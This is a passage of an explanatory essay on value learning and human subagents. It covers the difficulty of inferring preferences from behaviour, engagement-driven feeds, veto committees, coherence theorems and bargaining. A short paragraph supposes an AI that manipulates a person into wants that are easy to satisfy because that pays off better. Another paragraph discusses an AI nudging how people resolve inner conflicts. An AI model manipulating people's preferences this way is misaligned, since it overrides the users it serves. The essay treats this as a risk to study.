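When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. Any pair that fits contains enough information to reproduce π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. The three trivial pairs need only π and a few more lines of code, so they are about as simple as possible. A sensible pair has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If a sensible pair does fit, reversing both its planner and its reward produces the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity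 can't be used to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

Part of this is argued, not proved, because nobody has a formal definition of a "sensible" pair. Armstrong and Mindermann could only give reasons to think such a pair would be more complex than the trivial ones. Rohin Shah, who introduced a plain-language version by Armstrong, also cautioned that the proof is specific to one measure of simplicity. He considered it suggestive but not conclusive for the methods machine learning researchers use to favour simple models.

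In that version, Armstrong described an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses button X, and then switches to a different one. X may have overridden what the agent wanted, freed it to do what it had always wanted, or changed what it enjoys. The agent's button presses would be the same in all three cases. Stress could act like X for the person with the phone. They may value rest and lose control under stress, or want the phone all along and hold back when calm, or benefit from different things in each state. Subagents can cause such a switch, but the ambiguity exists even without them.

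The situation becomes more dangerous if the AI can press X. Armstrong and Mindermann considered an AI that thinks wants created by manipulation are very unlikely to be the person's real ones, but could be. If the AI can create a want that is extremely easy to satisfy, manipulation may still have the higher expected gain.

One commenter found the result less worrying because obvious assumptions rule out the absurd pairs. Someone who uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, is clearly not anti-rational. Armstrong agreed that particular pairs were easy to exclude but thought a vast number would remain. Adding examples until only the right pair was left would amount to specifying the person's values by hand. He still wanted to make inverse reinforcement learning work, and saw the task as finding the right "normative assumptions" about what people are likely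 to want and what counts as a mistake. People must already share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about one another's motives.

Information about what happens inside a person's head could help, as Sotala had argued on other grounds. Armstrong and Mindermann imagined a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand but whose opponent, Bob, is betting confidently. She calls his bet, perhaps because she thinks she has the better cards and wants the money, or perhaps because she trusts Bob's confidence and wants to flatter him by letting him win. An observer could tell which from her reasoning, but only if they knew what each part of it represented.

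### What more assumptions can recover

Later work shows how much an AI's ability to learn preferences depends on its assumptions about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying several film genres before settling on thrillers. If the AI knows only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can do well at finding the best option by assuming the person's latest choice was right. But no method can reliably learn how much better that option is than the others. Someone who now watches only thrillers gives no further evidence about whether they prefer comedies to documentaries.

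The AI can learn more if the person follows the noisy-choice formula and their own estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. It can then infer the relative rewards, up to a fixed total, from how often the person makes each choice. Random errors help because people choose a slightly worse option more often than a much worse one. But these results assume a single, fixed reward function. Stress keeps returning for the person with the phone, so they may never settle down, and more data would then not bring the AI closer to one right answer.

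Pooling choices from different people distorts the inferred utilities in a similar way. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes also recording how long each choice takes, which makes it possible to recover the group's average preference without knowing who made which choice. For the person with the phone, the true average of the calm and stressed gaps would be +0.27, compared with +0.20 from the pooled choices. If 90 per cent of the moments were stressful, the true average would be +1.16 instead of +1.10. The correction changes little in this case, and the average still depends on how often the person is stressed.

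### Engagement and stated preference

Online platforms infer preferences from behaviour on an enormous scale. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compared a platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because a guest keeps emptying it. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

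In their mathematical model, each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". If an item appeals to system 1, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit the platform at all. Let p be the probability that an item appeals to system 1, and q the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more. An item is worth v on average to system 2 until it has had enough, and spending the same time elsewhere is worth W. Then:

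expected session length = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

expected benefit = (v - W)/(1 - q) - pW/(1 - p)

The last term in each equation covers the items that the user views after system 2 has had enough. With v = 2 and W = 1, for example, the results are:

| Content | Session length | Benefit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8, p = 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer: q = 0.83, p = 0 | 6 | 6 |
| More compulsive: q = 0.8, p = 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
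| Very compulsive: q = 0.8, p = 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

A platform that measures only session length can't tell the two middle rows apart, even if its owners want to make users happy. If it keeps making the content more compulsive, sessions grow longer until the expected benefit becomes negative, and then the user suddenly quits.

This model is theoretical and uses no platform data. Kleinberg and colleagues also chose to treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. That is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind, and it could not have been inferred from session lengths.

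In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for a gap between engagement and stated preference on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted engagement such as replies and retweets, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

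Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But participants rated the tweets it selected only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological ones. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were also considerably angrier.

This gap fits the subagent model if different parts of the mind drive quick reactions and considered answers, but it does not prove the model. A single agent with a bad habit could behave the same way, and some participants may have given answers that made them look good. The differences were also small, and the audit compared two feeds rather than each person's clicks with their answers.

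It is also unclear whether an AI should simply trust what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by stated preference, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because the re-ranking removed tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the participant's own side. The share of tweets hostile to the other side stayed about the same.

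Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a broader mismatch on X (formerly Twitter) between users' stated values and the values that the algorithm promoted. They collected the feeds of 715 US users in late 2024 and had a language model label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring. Users' stated values tended to match those in posts from accounts they followed, with an average correlation of 0.30, but correlated slightly negatively with the values that the algorithm promoted (-0.15).

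Epstein and colleagues suspected that replies were part of the cause. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but their replies matched much less well, and Democrats replied slightly more to content that conflicted with their values. X's algorithm can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so it may learn from people's arguments and show them more posts to argue with. They did not test this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 participants.

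If the explanation is right, the algorithm could misread even a person with consistent preferences. Someone who replies angrily to a post may be acting on the values they state, but the algorithm would treat the reply as a sign that they want more posts like it.

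## Whether conflicting subagents can be combined into one set of values

An AI could know everything about a person's subagents and still have to decide what to do when they disagree. It could let them vote. Suppose the person has a free evening, and three subagents rank the possible activities differently.

| | Ambition | Sociability | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st choice | Work | Friends | Rest |
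| 2nd choice | Friends | Rest | Work |
| 3rd choice | Rest | Work | Friends |

Two of the three put work above friends, two put friends above rest, and two put rest above work. Each subagent is consistent, but the group's preferences run in a circle, like those of the person choosing between flats. The result therefore depends on the order of the votes. If the AI first compares work with friends and then compares the winner with rest, the person rests. If it starts with friends and rest, the person works, and if it starts with rest and work, the person sees friends.

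Other ways of combining rankings have related problems. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any rule that always gives a consistent group ranking breaks at least one of three conditions: no single voter dictates the result, the group prefers A to B whenever every voter does, and the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two.

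### Committees with vetoes

A group can avoid cyclic preferences if it leaves some options unranked. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagined a two-member committee that changes its pizza only if both members agree. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. They will trade a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and a one-topping pizza for one with both. But they won't swap one topping for the other, because one member always objects.

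The committee has incomplete preferences, meaning it leaves some pairs of options unranked and keeps whichever option it already has. An indifferent agent would be willing to swap the two if it cost nothing. Members veto anything that leaves them worse off, so the committee can't be exploited in the way the person with the flats could be, through a series of trades that brings it back to where it started with less money.

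Wentworth also argued the converse, that any agent with acyclic preferences over finitely many options has the same preferences as some committee of this kind. The committee can have one member for each complete ranking compatible with the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers B to A, every member agrees to move from A to B. If it doesn't, at least one member ranks A higher and vetoes the move.

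A much smaller committee is usually enough. The smallest possible number of members is called the order dimension. For the pizzas it is two, because each option can be described by two numbers, with (0, 0) for cheese, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both. The committee accepts a change if at least one number rises and neither falls. A complete ranking has an order dimension of one, so an ordinary utility maximizer is a committee of one. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

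Wentworth was interested in preferences that depend on history. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. He attributed such preferences to a hidden internal state. For instance, a financial market may accept or refuse the same trade depending on which of its traders are rich, and the traders will not redistribute their wealth on their own. Human behaviour also seems to depend heavily on history, so he hypothesized that people usually act roughly like committees of utility maximizers. He would bet that an AI able to scan a whole brain and calculate its preferences would find several optimizers negotiating rather than one.

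This argument depends mainly on the unanimity rule, which Sotala's subagents don't follow. They make bids, and the heavier bids win. In the comments on the post, one reader suggested that the two accounts are compatible if we count only the subagents strong enough to block a particular decision. Protectors fit this description well because their bids carry heavy weight.

But the guarantee against exploitation then holds only while the same subagents have vetoes. Suppose someone pays $10 in the evening to swap a late train ticket for an early one, then wakes up exhausted and pays $10 to swap it back. Every subagent with a veto at the time may have approved each trade, yet the person has lost $20 and has the original ticket. This case follows from combining Wentworth's committee with Sotala's shifting weights, though Wentworth's post does not discuss it.

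### Trading vetoes

By 2023 Wentworth had changed his mind about committees, after a long argument with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that members with vetoes can do better by giving some of them up. Their example is again a shared pizza, with these utilities:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
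| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both subagents prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. No utility function describes the pair's combined preferences. Treating the disagreements as ties would give all three toppings the same utility, so pepperoni could not rank above mushroom.

John and David receive random offers to replace their current pizza. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. If both gave up these vetoes, the pair could move from mushroom to pepperoni in two steps, a change both would like. But if one kind of offer is much more common than the other, giving up the vetoes could be bad for one of them.

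A simplified version shows how to fix this. Suppose that a quarter of the time they have mushroom and get a single offer of anchovy, and the rest of the time they have anchovy and get a single offer of pepperoni.

| Agreement | Final pizza | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/4 mushroom, 3/4 anchovy | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Both give them up | 1/4 anchovy, 3/4 pepperoni | 2.50 | 2.25 |
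| John gives his up; David does so with probability 1/3 | 3/4 anchovy, 1/4 pepperoni | 1.50 | 2.75 |

David would refuse the second agreement, but both gain from the third because its lottery keeps the total chance of anchovy the same and replaces the chance of mushroom with a chance of pepperoni. One utility function describes the pair after the draw, either way it goes. If David has to give up his veto, they rank the toppings sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he doesn't, they can treat pepperoni and anchovy as tied.

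Wentworth and Lorell argued that subagents can make a deal, using a lottery, whenever the group prefers B to A but ranks neither against some third option C. The subagents would keep making these deals until none were left, and the group would then act like a single utility maximizer. What it maximized would depend on the bargaining and the lotteries.

They listed several gaps in the argument. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan ahead when they sign the contract. This could make sense if someone else, such as a designer or evolution, had set their preferences beforehand. Otherwise, John and David should also consider what they could later trade a pizza for. A mushroom pizza is worth more if many vegetarians want to swap sausage for it, and less once John and David learn that few vegetarians are around. The contract would then have to specify how to respond to new information.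 John and David might also disagree about which offers are coming, and then no lottery may attract them both, although bets or insurance might help.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), Soares's record of the earlier argument, shows that he and Wentworth still disagreed about what it meant for people. Soares argued that capable agents would avoid passing up guaranteed gains, using side payments if necessary. Wentworth answered that this would not lead the pancreas and the thalamus to make such deals. He thought that learning human values requires a theory of how people actually behave, not how ideally intelligent agents would, and he still expected most people to resemble his original committee more than a single agent. Soares agreed that many existing systems are bad at taking guaranteed gains.

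A commenter on the dialogue added that subagents that care about very different things may struggle to trade even if both would benefit. They would need a chain of intermediaries, each with something to gain, much as a medieval French villager would have needed help to send $10 to a villager in China.

### Whether preferences have to be complete

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave a different reason to doubt that agents are under pressure to adopt a single utility function. AI safety researchers had often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent who doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that it considers worse than another available one. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley found that none of the theorems they cited proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, establishes which preferences a utility function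 can represent, but not what happens to agents with other preferences.

Thornley's main concern was completeness. A person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if someone adds a dollar to the egg. If the egg and the album were exactly tied, the extra dollar would make the person prefer the egg. This incompleteness exposes them to a money pump, because they might swap the egg and a dollar for the album and then swap the album for the egg alone. But they can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. This policy never makes them act against a preference, as long as their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the available trades.

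Thornley made a similar reply to the contract argument. If John and David can see that accepting anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, they can plan both swaps and need no contract. If they can't see it, they won't know they have missed anything, so they have no reason to change their preferences. Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which trades are coming. Thornley answered that they can treat a swap to anchovy as a gamble with some chance of pepperoni, and compare that gamble with keeping the mushroom pizza.

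Sami Petersen supported Thornley's side in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) by proving that agents who plan ahead using a suitable rule can avoid both sure losses and missed gains, even under uncertainty, without completing their preferences. An observer might think such an agent had acquired a preference because it follows through on a plan. Petersen's example is a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict its choice, but it could just as well have set off towards the water.

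Thornley and Petersen were mainly interested in designing AI systems that don't resist shutdown. For value learning, their results mean that an AI need not treat every gap in a person's preferences as a mistake to correct. But the results don't show that people have the foresight to handle those gaps well, and the person with the train tickets evidently lacked it.

### Contracts inside one person

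John and David can rely on their contract because neither can cancel it alone, but a person's subagents may not have this security. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger and sexual arousal change how impatient people are and how they judge risks, and that scarcity makes them focus on immediate relief. If such states also shift power between subagents, a subagent may agree to a compromise while it is weak and break it once it is strong. None of the writers on contracts worked out this case.

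People sometimes bind themselves to a decision, for example by having their bank move money into savings on payday or by leaving their phone with a friend during an exam. This shows that they could enforce the decision, but not that their subagents had agreed to it. Someone who gives up their phone while calm may be carrying out a fair compromise, or the calm subagents may be using their temporary control against the others. An AI that helped enforce the decision would have to know whether it was a fair compromise.

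Sotala considered the same instability in a 2019 comment about ethics. He thought one purpose of ethics is to find principles that all of a person's subagents can broadly accept. Fear or arousal can temporarily give some subagents more power, so the principles should stop those subagents from doing things the others would immediately reverse. He saw this as a continuing negotiation over particular problems, and compared asking which world is better in general to asking whether a hammer is better than a saw. On this view, there may be no final ranking for an AI to discover. Sotala said he was still working out what his model meant for alignment, and he did not turn the idea into a design.

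### What an AI could do about a conflict

In 2016, Sotala had made the more definite proposal that the AI predict how the person would resolve a conflict by thinking about it. He drew on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of moral reasoning. Abortion may feel wrong to someone when they think about the fetus and right when they think about the woman. They may go back and forth, building a case for each side, until one feels right. An AI could simulate this process using more of the person's intuitions than they could consider at once, and suggest perspectives they had missed.

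Sotala warned that the result could depend on the order in which the person considers their dilemmas, because an intuition that loses once may become weaker. For example, suppose that someone's intuitions about honesty, loyalty and fairness have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and that losing halves an intuition's strength. Loyalty beats fairness if that conflict comes first, but if loyalty has already lost to honesty, its strength has fallen to 2 and it loses to fairness.

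He thought an AI could use this flexibility to nudge a person towards whichever resolution would be easiest to satisfy, or towards values that many people could share. He would allow this only if the person's current values endorsed it, and noted that some people might prefer to resolve their conflicts without help. But this safeguard is weakest when a person's subagents conflict, which is also when it is most needed, because the subagents may disagree about whether to accept the nudge.

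*Mental subagent implications for AI Safety* (moridinamael, 2021) suggests having the subagents judge one another. For each subagent, the AI would ask how all the others would feel if that subagent got what it wanted, perhaps weighting the answers by how much suffering this would cause. It might then ignore subagents with very low scores, such as an inner toddler who wants everyone to obey. But it could also discard drives that people would badly miss. Sex, status-seeking and ambition could all score poorly because they involve selfish or competitive impulses.

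Protectors would cause another problem for this vote. Eric, who can't refuse favours, has a protector that would feel terrible if the part of him that wants to refuse got its way. The AI would count that fear against the part that wants to refuse, even though that part is right. moridinamael recognized that some subagents rest on false beliefs and disappear once the person sees this, but thought that removing every such subagent might drive people insane. The essay instead favours gently guiding people towards their own realizations, and checking whether they would say they wanted something both before and after getting it.

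A commenter on *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* thought it would be good news if a mind were a collection of agents with their own utility functions, because aligning an AI with them would be "not too hard" once there was a fair way to divide utility. Finding a fair way takes some care, because adding utilities means little without some way to compare their scales. For example, adding John's and David's utilities gives pepperoni 5 points and anchovy 4. Tripling all of David's numbers doesn't change his preferences, but anchovy then wins by 10 to 9.

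The mathematician John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution avoids this by multiplying the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal and choosing the option with the highest product. If sausage is unavailable and they will have plain cheese unless they agree, pepperoni scores 6, anchovy 3 and mushroom 2. Tripling David's numbers triples all three scores, so pepperoni still wins. But if they already have anchovy, David would gain nothing by switching to pepperoni. The result therefore depends on the starting point, and it is not obvious what that should be for a person whose subagents have been struggling for years.

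Kulveit acknowledged that subagents might bargain or trade their way to something like a single utility function, but cautioned that the result might not last. He expected them to agree easily on some things, such as avoiding a horrible death.

### Alternatives to combining preferences

Some apparent conflicts may disappear if the AI understands why a person wants each thing. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that values have a rational structure because people want many things as a means to others. In the paper, an outcome's value is its intrinsic value plus its expected effect on other things the person cares about. Suppose Miriam values having flu at -100 and not having it at 0, and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. The vaccine is then worth 15 to her, even if she gets nothing else out of it.

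A utility function could record the 15 but not the reason for it. An AI that knows the reason can also predict wants that a person has never had a chance to show, such as not wanting a scorpion in their bedroom. It could also notice when two subagents want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. Better information might settle that kind of dispute, but it would not help if the subagents wanted different things for their own sake. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they falsely believe it is harmless.

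In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rejected preferences as the target of alignment. They argued that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. An assistant following such standards would not have to settle every conflict in its user's mind, but it would still need to know what a good assistant does when the user asks for something at night and regrets it in the morning.

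Kanwal and Tran see a difficulty in the way contact with an AI changes people's preferences. They describe preferences as having layers, from immediate urges to goals, identity and abstract values, and cite experiments in which the wording of a question changes the answer. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. An AI that asks about a conflict may therefore help to create the preference it records. They propose judging an AI by how it influences people's preferences over time, including whether people endorse the changes on reflection and whether the AI avoids manipulating them. But someone still has to decide which influences are acceptable, and a person's subagents could disagree about that too.

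AI developers have to choose some working rule in the meantime. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI wrote that its models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by the company and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of those values. This allows for other evidence, but an instruction may still come from whichever subagents are in control when the person writes it.

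Kulveit continued to look for a more general theory in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), where he argued that researchers lack good mathematics for agents made of other agents, such as companies, states and possibly minds. Game theory describes both players and their coalitions, but usually as different kinds of object. He wants a theory that treats the whole and its parts as the same kind of thing and allows them to have beliefs and goals about each other. Richard Ngo took up a similar project in *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025), which treats agents as coalitions of cooperating and competing subagents.

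Kulveit hopes that such a theory could eventually define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He observed that some people seem to live under an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motivations, while he tries to get his own desires to cooperate. Both kinds of person might make consistent choices, so an AI that checked only for consistency could not tell them apart.
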